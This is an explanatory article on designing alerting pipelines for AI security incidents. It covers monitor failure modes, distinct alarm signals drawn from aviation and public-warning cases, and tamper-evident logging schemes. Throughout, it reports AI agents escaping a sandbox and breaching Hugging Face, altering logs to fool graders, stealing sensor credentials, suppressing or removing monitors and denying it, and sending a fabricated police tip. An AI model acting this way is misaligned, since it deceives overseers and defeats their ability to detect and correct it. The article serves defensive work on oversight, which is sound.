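# Alerting for AI security incidents and the design of reliable alarm signals

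## What an alerting pipeline is and how it can fail

An alerting pipeline is the series of steps that takes a report of a possible incident from the program that detects it to someone who can act on it. AI developers run such pipelines to find out when a model takes unauthorized actions, or when an outsider attacks the model or the machines it runs on. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued after both, and the intrusion began on 11 July.

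An alert is a message stating that a monitored condition has occurred and that someone or something should respond. An alarm is an alert that demands prompt action. What counts as an incident is less settled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that some cover only harm that has already happened, while others include events that could have caused harm.

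*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as an occurrence in which AI that acts on its own takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an occurrence that fell short of a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The definition excludes actions that an attacker induced, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the system reads, but a developer needs alerts for those too.

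### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a developer is testing a new model as an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to run commands, open files and call other programs. The test is an evaluation run, in which the agent works through a set of tasks and a program scores the results. The agent works inside a sandbox, a computing environment that is cut off from the internet and the developer's other machines. Some hours in, without being asked to, the agent begins trying one address after another on an internal network outside the sandbox.

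The first part of the pipeline is the sensor, which detects the activity. In this case it is a program on the network that records the time, origin and destination of every connection attempt in a log (a running record of events). The three agencies name four layers to monitor: the model, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), the host computer and the network. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that this list omits identity records, which cover the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. He points out that agents do not write those records themselves.

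A detector then tests the sensor's readings against a condition. The simplest kind is a rule, such as "raise an alert when one sandbox tries more than fifty addresses in a minute". Other AI models can also serve as detectors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered detector for misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Lightweight classifiers screen the model's internal activity, a reviewer model examines the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs whatever the reviewer flags. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), for sensitive workloads another automated step compares the transcript with network records before a person receives an alert.

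If the scan meets the condition, the detector's result becomes a message. A useful message includes which agent made the attempts, in which run, against which network, and when they began, along with a severity grade. It is sent over a channel such as a pager, chat room, email list or dashboard. The recipient here is the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to be reachable tonight. The response is whatever she does next, such as ending the run, pausing it, cutting the sandbox off from the network, waking a colleague who knows the evaluation, or deciding that the scan is harmless and letting the agent continue.

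### Senders and recipients

At an AI developer, automated monitors send most alerts, and on-call staff usually receive them first. At least two specialist teams support the on-call staff. A security team looks for intrusions and escapes, and an alignment team studies why a model behaves the way it does. An agent that scans a network concerns both teams, and OpenAI acknowledged after July that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident.

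People send alerts too. In an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services (Yan et al., 2025, cited in Sidhu et al.), humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some people who notice problems work outside the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that an OpenAI model had carried out two unsanctioned actions during one of its cyber evaluations, a finding OpenAI later published. Affected third parties may also notice a problem before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI had evidence that its models might be involved.

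For this reason, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers open channels for reports from affected third parties. They also list notices that developers send to those parties and to government. California law also requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

### Eight ways to fail

An alert can go wrong at every stage, and the person at the far end often cannot tell which stage failed.

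| Stage | Failure | What the recipient notices |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or detector | No alert | Nothing |
| Detector | False alert | An ordinary-looking alert |
| Message | Misunderstood alert | An alert that seems to mean something else |
| Message | Altered or deleted alert | Wrong details, or nothing |
| Channel | Undelivered alert | Nothing |
| Any stage before the recipient | Dead pipeline | Nothing |
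| Recipient | Ignored alert | One more alert among many |
| Response | Alert nobody has authority to act on | An alert with no clear next step |

Four of the eight failures can leave the recipient with no message, just as on a day when nothing is wrong.

The most common reason for a missing alert is probably that nobody put a sensor in the right place. OpenAI already had monitors for misaligned behaviour in the summer of 2026, but Diario TI notes that they were not active in the evaluations where the July incident began. The June alert came from a cybersecurity tool that picked up network activity. Coverage can also be thin. For part of Anthropic's internal traffic, monitors reviewed only a 0.2% sample. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that the incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part of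 the traffic.

Designers partly choose how many false alerts a pipeline produces. OpenAI sets its first layer of classifiers to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms in return, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Later layers filter these out. If a backup program opens many connections and a rule classifies this as a scan, the alert is a false positive, because there was no scan. If the company's own testers scan the network with permission, the alert is a benign trigger, because it correctly reports a scan that is harmless. Tightening the rule helps with the false positive, but handling the benign trigger requires information about who has permission to do what.

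Staff can misjudge an alert even when it is true. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the alert of 27 June among the signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". According to OpenAI's own, slightly different account, the on-call staff investigated the alert, traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that the run need not stop. They had the alert but misjudged how much it mattered.

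AI models have already attempted tampering, though the known attempts have had limited success. OpenAI found that models in the July incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors receive. More worrying for the alerting pipeline, agents that broke into OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July gained access to sensor credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. Depending on how such a tool works, someone with those credentials might be able to send false readings that appear to come from a sensor.

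The channel failed in a later episode. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a coding agent at OpenAI that suppressed a monitor's alerts. The monitor kept recording findings, but no human heard of them. Channels also fail by design. Diario TI reports that, as of late October 2026, OpenAI's notices to human responders worked only during office hours, except during the training of its most advanced models. On that schedule, an alert raised on Friday night waits until Monday.

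A pipeline that has stopped working is harder to spot than a lost message, since there is no message to find. In a second case from Help Net Security's report, an agent removed a monitor during routine engineering work and denied it when the user asked. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent launched new workloads with monitoring switched off. To the person receiving alerts, these workloads appear to have no problems. One remedy is to treat the loss of a monitor as an emergency in itself. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise developers to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI).

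Responders can miss an alert that arrives intact if it is one of too many. A responder who has closed forty harmless scan alerts in a week may close the forty-first without opening the log. Sidhu and colleagues point to the overhead of sorting and checking large numbers of alerts, and expect balancing sensitivity against that burden to get harder as AI systems grow.

Lastly, a recipient may read an alert promptly and understand it, but not know whether she is allowed to act. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet from a supposedly closed environment. According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, the contact came at 09:50, a highest-priority alert followed at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05, but the run continued until 12:34. The Hungarian news site Origo explains the delay in *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább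 leállították* (2026): OpenAI had expected the system to stop the run automatically, but it didn't, and it was unclear whether staff should stop it by hand. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* presents the same event as a success, because a person was looking at the alert while the run was still going. The sensor, the detector and the channel did work, since the alert came within twelve minutes of the contact, but the decision to stop the run took another two and a half hours.

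### Logs, incident reports and blocks

People use "monitoring" loosely for several different things. A log is a record that software writes whether or not anything is wrong, and it may go unread for months. Logs make detection and later investigation possible, but a log entry about the scanning agent doesn't oblige anyone to look at it. The entry becomes an alert only when a detector picks it out and a message goes to someone who should respond.

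An incident report is written afterwards to explain what happened to managers, a regulator or the public. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives a provider two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. Those deadlines suit a report that people will learn from, but an alert has to arrive sooner. In July the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several clusters in under thirteen hours.

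A block stops an action, as when a firewall refuses an agent's connections or a filter rejects a dangerous request before it reaches the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures, which makes sense because a block can work perfectly without alerting anyone. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. OpenAI's timeline of the incident lists no alert from the refusal. Although the agent had already gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, an alert would still have been useful because the intrusion into Hugging Face had not yet begun. OpenAI's plan of action since the incident includes controls that raise alerts on attempts to get around network restrictions, successful or not.

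### The four outcomes of detection

Any stretch of monitored activity either contains an incident or does not, and the detector either raises an alert or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit: the agent scans the internal network and the rule fires | False alarm: a software update looks like a scan and the rule fires |
| **No alert** | Miss: the agent scans a network that no sensor covers | Correct silence: the agent keeps to its task and the rule stays quiet |

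"False alarm" is the older name for a false positive. The table covers only detection, so the alert of 20 September counts as a hit even though the run continued for another two and a half hours.

How an event is classified depends on the definition of an incident, so two developers could publish very different error rates for identical detectors. Suppose the agent scans the network, finds nothing and gives up. Under the US agencies' wording, this could be a near-miss or even a control incident, and a team that wants to hear of either would count the alert as a hit. The EU's "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has occurred, so a team using that definition would count the same alert as a false alarm.

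Hits and false alarms leave a message that someone can check, but misses and correct silences don't, so a developer has to go looking for its misses. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its first layer passes as harmless on to the next layer, which gives some idea of what the first layer misses. It also replays recorded activity from old incidents through its current monitors. The monitors would have alerted the security team to the July incident about thirty minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than thirty hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. The engineers also knew what the July incident looked like when they expanded the monitors, so the replay is weak evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar kind of incident.

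Some missed incidents are found only by accident or after a long search. According to the TechRadar article, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and the incident went undetected for 72 days.

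## Distinct signals: an alarm that cannot be mistaken for something else

An alert can arrive on time with every detail correct and still fail because the recipient mistakes it for something else. An alarm is distinct if a recipient under stress can tell it from every other signal they might receive, from a test, and from an equipment fault. The definition includes stress because most people can tell two similar tones apart in a quiet room with a manual to consult.

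An alarm can be loud, urgent or detailed without being distinct. A loud alarm may wake the on-call engineer but leave her with no idea what is wrong. Two equally urgent alarms may call for quite different actions. Detail helps only once she starts reading, and a long message about a network scan may look just like the harmless ones she closed earlier in the week.

### One horn for two warnings

On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios Airways took off from Larnaca with its cabin pressurization set to manual instead of automatic. The air in the cabin thinned as the plane climbed, the pilots lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died. The fullest account is *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), by Greece's air accident investigation board (AAIASB).

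At 06:12:38, as the aircraft passed 12,040 feet, a horn sounded to warn the pilots that cabin pressure was too low. They should have put on their oxygen masks and stopped the climb. Instead, within half a minute, they switched the autopilot off and on again, then disconnected the automatic throttle, pulled the throttles back and reconnected it. Those actions fit the takeoff warning, which sounds when a crew tries to take off with the flaps or other controls in the wrong position. The 737 used the same horn for both warnings, although the takeoff warning works only on the ground.

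The mistake had a plausible explanation, though AAIASB conceded that it looks irrational in hindsight. Pilots hear this horn almost only in connection with takeoff, including when the captain briefly advances the throttles before departure to test it. Most never experience a pressurization failure in ordinary flying. A sudden loud noise tends to trigger a practised reaction before conscious thought, and pilots had practised reaching for the throttles. The routine test may therefore have strengthened the horn's association with takeoff rather than with pressurization.

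There are other possible explanations. The captain, a German speaking English under stress, may have understood the warning but called it a takeoff configuration warning when he radioed the airline because that name was more familiar. The investigators couldn't rule this out, but the throttle movements are evidence against it. Lack of oxygen impaired both pilots at some point in the climb, though the captain's speech on the radio was still normal 44 seconds before the horn began. EASA (2009), the European aviation safety agency, described the crew as taking the horn for a false takeoff warning. If so, they mistook it for another alarm and also thought that alarm was faulty.

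Two more ambiguous signals followed. A general caution light directed the pilots to the overhead panel, where indicators for equipment cooling and the passengers' oxygen masks came on at about the same time. The crew left the caution light on for 53 seconds, so the second problem could not trigger it again. The captain pursued the cooling problem and told a ground engineer that his cooling lights were "off". The engineer replied that this was normal. AAIASB believed the captain meant that lights labelled OFF were lit, which indicated a fault. The engineer then asked him to confirm that the pressurization panel was on automatic, and the captain asked where the circuit breakers were. The last radio transmission ended less than eight minutes after the horn started.

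The horn was loud throughout and probably made things worse. The investigators concluded that the noise kept the pilots from concentrating on the problem. The button to silence it was beside the pressurization controls, so a pilot had to recognize a pressurization problem to use it.

Other crews had confused the two warnings before the Helios accident. The accident eventually led to changes in the 737 cockpit so that crews would identify the cabin warning correctly, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary, *Helios Airways Flight 52, HCY522*.

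### A live message in place of a test

A signal can also be hard to tell from its own test. In 1971, the US government could interrupt radio and television through the Emergency Broadcast System. The National Warning Center in Colorado tested the system every Saturday over a teletype network that printed messages in newsrooms. On Saturday 20 February, an operator sent the tape for a real emergency instead of the test tape. The history writer Erin Blakemore recounts that stations received an order in the president's name to stop normal broadcasting at once, along with the code word "hatefulness", which matched the one they held for a genuine alert.

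In an account for the Goethe-Institut, a German cultural institute, Flawn Williams recalls watching the message print in the newsroom of a Chicago television station. The staff were used to a test from the warning center at about 8:30 on Saturday mornings. The code word meant a real emergency, but the day of the week suggested a test. Ending an alert required another code word, and the center took more than 40 minutes to send a valid cancellation. Hoffbeck (2020) reports that the fright lasted 18 minutes for radio listeners in North Dakota.

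The fix at the sending end was simple. The live tape had been right next to the test tape, so investigators told the center to keep the live tape in a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter, Hoffbeck writes. An operator would then have to do something physically different to send a real warning. For the receiving end, Broadcasting (1971) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, authorized the news agencies AP and UPI to check emergency messages with government officials. That check would catch a wrong tape but would delay a real warning somewhat.

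The code word did not help because it showed only that the message came from the warning center, which was true. Digital signatures, a modern way to check who sent a message, have the same limit. In 2018, the FCC required broadcasters' equipment to reject alerts with invalid signatures, according to *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts* by NPSTC, a US public safety communications council. But if an authorized operator picked the wrong message, it would still have a valid signature.

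### A drill mistaken for an attack

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency falsely warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. Wiley (2018) described the events to the FCC in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. The night-shift supervisor wanted to drill the incoming day shift without notice. At 8:05 a.m. he telephoned the watch center, pretended to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it contained the text of a live alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill".

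Three officers heard the call. The one at the alerting terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but missed the word "exercise". At 8:07 he chose a live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The prompt to confirm that he wanted to send "this Alert" had the same wording for live and test messages, and he clicked yes. The public message ended with "this is not a drill", the sentence that had misled him. KPBS (2018) reported that the phrase had been used in Hawaii before, in the warning of the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor.

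The officer refused to speak to FCC staff, so their preliminary findings did not settle whether he believed a missile was coming or knew it was a drill and picked the wrong message. He accurately remembered the misleading sentence, which supports his account. The final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, concluded that he had believed the threat was real.

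Human error played a part, since the other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told senators that requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped the alert, because only one person was mistaken. But the script was also bad, because if drills include "this is not a drill", the phrase can no longer mark a real attack. In its final recommendations, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser lists, the FCC tells agencies to leave the phrase out of tests and write "this is a test" instead.

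The correction took 38 minutes, although the agency knew of the mistake almost at once. The alert sounded on the officer's own phone at 8:08, and the agency's director informed the governor at 8:09. At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert. This stopped equipment from sending it again, but did not remove it from phones or notify anyone that it was false. A notice went out on social media at 8:20. Staff did not meet to discuss a correction over the original alerting systems until 8:27, and they had to decide which official category it belonged to. They then called FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and everyone on the call agreed on "Civil Emergency Message" within 45 seconds. The correction went out at 8:45.

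Most of the delay occurred because Hawaii had no prepared message to tell people that the last alert was false. Hawaii has since written one, and Wiley reported that the agency also decided to require two officers for every alert and test. He noted that other agencies usually keep live alerts separate from tests, behind a different login or in a different program, and that some software marks them with different colours or watermarks. AI developers who run drills could copy all of this with little effort.

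### How well people learn alarm sounds

The Helios problem is harder in hospitals, where many machines can sound at once. The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, originally gave each category of problem, such as heart, breathing or drug delivery, its own short melody. The melodies differ mainly in pitch, and listeners found them hard to learn and easy to confuse.

The psychologist Judy Edworthy and her colleagues tested the melodies against several alternative sets of sounds for the same categories. These included auditory icons, sounds that resemble what they stand for, like a heartbeat for a heart problem or rattling pills for drug delivery. Listeners recognized the icons more easily than the melodies, and a later revision of the standard included them. People can name a sound more easily in an experiment than at a bedside while treating a patient, so success in the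 laboratory doesn't guarantee the right response on a ward. Failure in the laboratory is more informative, because a sound that people confuse in a quiet room is unlikely to be clearer in a noisy one.

AI developers mostly send alerts as text, so their equivalent of an auditory icon is a label that describes the situation in ordinary words. They can also give an alarm its own ringtone and channel. A red message in a chat room full of red messages has the same weakness as the melodies, because recipients must notice a small difference between similar signals.

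### Fields for what the recipient needs to know

Public warning agencies share a format for such messages, the Common Alerting Protocol. A sender fills in fixed fields as well as free text, and four of the fields are important for distinguishing one kind of message from another.

| Field | Question | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Is this real? | Actual, Exercise, System, Test, Draft |
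| Urgency | How soon should people act? | Immediate, Expected, Future, Past, Unknown |
| Severity | How serious is the threat? | Extreme, Severe, Moderate, Minor, Unknown |
| Certainty | How sure is the sender? | Observed, Likely, Possible, Unlikely, Unknown |

"Actual" means that recipients should act on the message. "Exercise" means that only people taking part in a drill should act. "Test" is for technical checks that recipients should disregard, including routine test alerts. "System" covers messages used to operate the alerting network itself, and "Draft" marks a message not yet ready for use.

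Separate fields for urgency, severity and certainty preserve information that a single grade often loses. If a developer grades every alert only as low, medium or high, a possible theft of a whole AI model and a confirmed but modest network fault might both be graded "medium", though the first needs investigation and the second needs a repair.

The status field accepts only one value, so a message can't be marked as both an exercise and actual, as the Hawaiian recording in effect was. A sender can still contradict that value in the free text, so alerting software should probably refuse any exercise message that contains "this is not a drill". But no field would have corrected the officer's belief that the missile was real, so he would have chosen "Actual".

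Here is an invented alert for the agent that scanned an internal network during an evaluation. The protocol has fields for all of it.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Actual |
| Message type | Alert |
| Event | AI agent reaching outside its sandbox |
| Urgency | Immediate |
| Severity | Severe |
| Certainty | Observed |
| Response type | Execute (carry out the instruction below) |
| Description | Since 02:14, the agent in evaluation run 212 has tried 340 addresses on the internal network. The run has no permission to use that network. Two machines answered. No sign so far that the agent has logged in to either. |
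| Instruction | Pause run 212 and disconnect its host computer from the network. Keep the logs. Then call the security lead. |

The certainty value applies to the event as the sender has named it. The sensor recorded the connection attempts, so "Observed" is right. If the event were "AI agent has broken into the internal network", the sender could justify only "Possible".

Suppose the engineer's phone shows only "port scan", which means trying the numbered entry points on one or more computers to see which respond. The label is accurate, but she has seen port scans before, from the company's own security testers and from outsiders probing its public servers, and she didn't need to pause an AI model for any of them. If she finds that the source is an evaluation of hacking skills, the scan may seem even less alarming, because agents in such evaluations are supposed to scan things. OpenAI's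 staff misjudged the alert of 27 June in much the same way.

"Port scan" describes only a technique. The event is an incident because an AI agent is doing the scanning, the target is outside the sandbox, and nobody gave permission. Those facts need to be in the first line of the alert, where a sleepy reader will see them.

### The case for one reserved alarm

A developer could go further and reserve a single top-level alarm, with its own sound and channel, for incidents that need action before anyone has worked out the cause. The argument rests on four premises:

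1. Some incidents leave too little time for a full diagnosis before the first response.
2. Under stress, people tend to respond to a signal as they have usually responded to it before.
3. An alarm that looks or sounds like routine alerts will therefore tend to get the routine response.
4. People confuse alarms more often when they have to learn many similar ones.

If these claims are true, the developer should have very few top-level alarms, preferably one, and should never use them for anything routine. In drills, staff should practise the response as well as hear the sound, and the message should say plainly that it is an exercise. Otherwise they may learn to associate the alarm with tests, as pilots associated the horn with takeoff.

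The first premise is clearly true of aircraft but somewhat less true of AI. The Helios crew had minutes to respond, whereas OpenAI's agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which is long enough for considerable investigation if someone is awake to start it. The Helios accident supports the second premise, although AAIASB had to infer the pilots' thoughts from their actions. The third premise follows fairly directly from the second, and the experiments with melodic medical alarms give some support to the fourth.

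A single alarm can safely cover every serious AI incident if the first response is the same for all of them. The Helios horn was dangerous because its two causes required different responses, masks in one case and throttles in the other. The AAIB, the UK's air accident investigators, described a 737 flight to Edinburgh in May 2025 on which the cabin altitude warning sounded. The pilots put on their masks and made an emergency descent. After levelling off, the commander found that the switches for the cabin air supply were off. The crew had responded correctly without knowing the cause, though the case doesn't prove that the redesigned cockpit helped. For an AI agent, the shared first response might be to pause the run and cut its network access.

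Senders may also inflate severity. If only the top alarm gets a quick answer, every team has a reason to use it, and it soon becomes another routine alert. The developer can limit this by tying the alarm to checkable conditions, such as a connection from a sandbox to a machine that is not on its permitted list. It can also review every use and drop conditions that keep raising the alarm for harmless activity. Hawaii's remedy, requiring a second person's approval, makes sense where a false alarm would frighten a whole state. It makes less sense for pausing an evaluation, which staff can usually restart, because waiting for approval could do more harm than an unnecessary pause.

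Novel AI behaviour is harder to accommodate because a list of prepared categories covers only what people anticipated. OpenAI has already found behaviour that does not fit neatly under either safety or security. Defining an alarm by the effect it detects helps. The cabin warning depends on cabin pressure, whatever caused it to fall. An AI alarm can likewise go off when an agent reaches a forbidden machine, whether the agent is misaligned, confused or under an attacker's control.

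However, some harmful behaviour may not cross any technical boundary. For example, the fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police might not have involved a forbidden connection. To cover such cases, a developer would have to let people raise the alarm on their own judgement, with severity marked "Unknown" if necessary. This exception makes inflation harder to control, because some people will raise the alarm for things that turn out not to matter.

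## Tamper evidence: knowing that an alert was altered, forged or removed

An alert with a clear label and its own sound must still reach the engineer unchanged. When she reads on her phone that the agent in run 212 has tried 340 addresses, she assumes that nobody has altered the message, and if no alerts arrive overnight, she assumes that nobody has removed one. Human intruders often tamper with logs to hide their actions. *Faster Yet Safer*, a paper on secure logging, cites a survey in which 87% of respondents named log tampering as a top evasion tactic. An AI agent that can break into computers could do the same to the alerts about itself.

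### Four guarantees

When people call an alert log "secure", they may mean any of four guarantees.

| Guarantee | Meaning | How it could fail for run 212 |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The alert came from the sender it names | An agent with stolen sensor credentials sends "scan over, no action needed" |
| Integrity | The content is what the sender wrote | Someone changes "run 212" to "run 221", and the engineer pauses the wrong run |
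| Completeness | No alert is missing | Someone deletes the alert before it reaches her |
| Consistency | Every recipient sees the same history | The engineer's log contains the alert, but an outside auditor's copy doesn't |

A system can detect some kinds of tampering without detecting others. If a sensor signs every alert, an engineer can detect forged or altered alerts but not deleted ones, because a deleted alert leaves no signature to check.

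Records can also be incomplete by accident. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises to study the July 2026 incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that most of the transcripts they received (step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning and actions) lacked a small part of the agent's activity. One cause was that containers, the isolated environments in which the agents ran, were reset.

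A record is tamper-evident if a later check will reveal that someone changed it, as a broken seal reveals that a medicine bottle has been opened. Such a record may still be easy to change, whereas a tamper-resistant one is hard to change. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop people from altering or destroying digital records in their own custody, so they aim for detection. They add that detection requires auditing, because tampering with a log that nobody examines will go unnoticed. A developer therefore needs a program that checks the log continually and raises an alarm when a check fails.

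### Linking each alert to the one before

Most of the methods use a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one character produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown input.

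In a hash chain, the hash of each alert also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), A(i))

Here A(i) is the alert with number i, and H is the hash function. In a log of three alerts, changing alert 2 changes h(2), which is an input to h(3), so h(3) changes as well. Anyone who kept the original h(3) can recompute the chain and see the mismatch. Deleting alert 2 or swapping it with alert 3 also produces a mismatch.

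However, computing the hashes requires no secret, so an intruder who controls the log can change alert 2, recompute h(2) and h(3), and produce a valid chain. The chain therefore protects alerts only up to the last hash that someone else has a copy of.

A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key that the sensor and the monitoring function share. The sensor computes a tag from the key and the alert, and attaches it to the alert. An intruder without the key can't compute the right tag for a changed alert. A digital signature works similarly, but uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking.

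The difference between a MAC and a signature matters in a dispute. The recipient of a MAC has the same key as the sensor and could have invented the alert, so the tag can't prove to a third party that the sensor sent it. A signature is better evidence because the recipient can verify it without having the private key.

Tags and signatures do not protect old alerts if an intruder takes over the machine where the sensor keeps its key. The intruder can then rewrite every alert in the log and compute a valid tag or signature for each one.

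### Discarding old keys

Cryptographers found a way around this problem in the late 1990s. In the version by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, which builds on earlier work by Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, the machine changes its key after every entry. Once it has used key K(i), it computes

K(i+1) = H(K(i))

and deletes K(i). The hash function is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to run backwards, so the current key is no help in finding earlier ones. This property is called forward security. The monitoring function keeps the first key on a different machine, from which it can compute all the later keys and check every tag.

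Suppose the sensor has recorded alerts 1, 2 and 3, and an agent then takes over its machine. The agent finds K(4).

| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Change alert 2 | Fails, because it needs K(2) |
| Delete alert 2 but keep alert 3 | Fails, because the numbering now has a gap |
| Write a false alert 4 | Works, because it has K(4) |
| Delete alerts 2 and 3 | Works, if the recipient doesn't know they existed |

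The scheme cannot prevent the false alert 4. Once the machine is taken over, the recipient has no reason to believe anything it sends. The earlier alerts are still trustworthy, and they probably describe the break-in. When agents got hold of OpenAI's sensor credentials in July 2026, a scheme like this could have protected only the readings from before that point.

Cutting off the end of the log is harder to detect, because a log that stops after alert 1 looks just like the log of a sensor that has had nothing to report since. To hide the deletion, though, the agent has to keep all new alerts out of the log from then on. It has no K(2) with which to write a new alert 2, and if it writes an alert 4, the numbers jump from 1 to 4.

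The simplest way to expose the cut is to send each alert to another machine as soon as it is created, so that the recipient already has alerts 2 and 3. A counter also helps if the recipient stores the highest number it has seen. If the sensor also sends an authenticated heartbeat, the recipient will notice when the heartbeats stop after a cut.

Another defence is to combine all the tags into one running value and delete the separate tags. An agent then can't hide the removal of the last two alerts, because it needs the value from just after alert 1, which no longer exists. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) describe a logging system, QuickLog2, that combines its tags in this way to make checking faster. They list coarse detection among the open problems of such systems, meaning that if a single combined tag fails, investigators know that someone changed the log but not which entry. KennyLoggings,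 another system they describe, keeps a separate tag for each entry. Separate tags are probably better for alerts, because alerts are far fewer than ordinary log entries and investigators need to know which alert to distrust.

All of this depends on the machine deleting every copy of its old keys. If a backup still contains K(2), an intruder who finds it can compute every later key and rewrite everything from alert 2 onwards.

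### Alerts from a machine under attack

The most important alert a machine ever sends may be the one about its own takeover. The intruder will have control of the machine within moments, perhaps before the alert has left. Bowers, Hart and colleagues (2013), in *PillarBox*, designed a relay for this situation. It works roughly as follows:

1. A detector on the machine raises an alert.
2. PillarBox encrypts the alert, protects it with the current key and puts it in a buffer, a temporary store on the same machine. The key then moves forward.
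3. The machine sends the contents of the buffer at regular intervals, whether or not there is a new alert.
4. The receiver checks what arrives and looks for gaps.

If the intruder takes control between the second and third steps, the alert is still on the machine, but the intruder can't read it or change it without detection. The intruder can destroy the whole buffer or stop the transmissions, but the receiver will notice either.

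The regular transmissions also provide what Bowers and colleagues call stealth. If a machine sent messages only when it had an alert, an intruder watching the network could learn which actions raise alerts and avoid them. Regular encrypted messages that all look alike hide whether the machine has raised an alert. This precaution makes sense for AI agents because Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July incident frequently reasoned about how to get past automated security checks.

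The buffer has to hold the most alerts the machine can produce between transmissions. If a machine can produce at most 100 alerts a second and transmits every ten seconds, it needs room for 1,000. With less room, an intruder could trigger a flood of harmless alerts and push the real one out before the next transmission.

Bowers and colleagues tested PillarBox with alerts about attacks on the alerting system itself and found that it could protect them from suppression and tampering. They judged its overhead to be minimal, based on measurements on individual machines and data from a large enterprise. *Faster Yet Safer* reports an overhead of 8% to 11% on programs that generate many log entries for KennyLoggings, which protects a computer's system logs with forward-secure tags. Protecting only alerts should add less overhead.

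PillarBox can't help if the intruder stops the alert before it reaches the buffer, or disables the detector before it raises one. A sensor outside the machine, such as one on the network, doesn't have this weakness, but it detects less of what happens inside.

### Short proofs for long logs

Verifiers must check a hash chain entry by entry, so proving that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data. Crosby and Wallach reduced this to 3 KB by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree.

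In a log of four alerts, for example, the log software hashes each alert to get L1, L2, L3 and L4. It then hashes these in pairs to get P = H(L1, L2) and Q = H(L3, L4), and hashes P and Q together to get the root, R = H(P, Q). The root depends on all four alerts, and the operator signs and publishes it.

To prove that alert 3 is in the log, the operator supplies L4 and P. The engineer hashes alert 3 herself to get L3, combines it with L4 to get Q, and combines P with Q. If the result equals the published root, the alert is in the log. This inclusion proof needs two hashes for four alerts, and one more each time the log doubles in size. A log of 2^20 alerts, slightly over a million, needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

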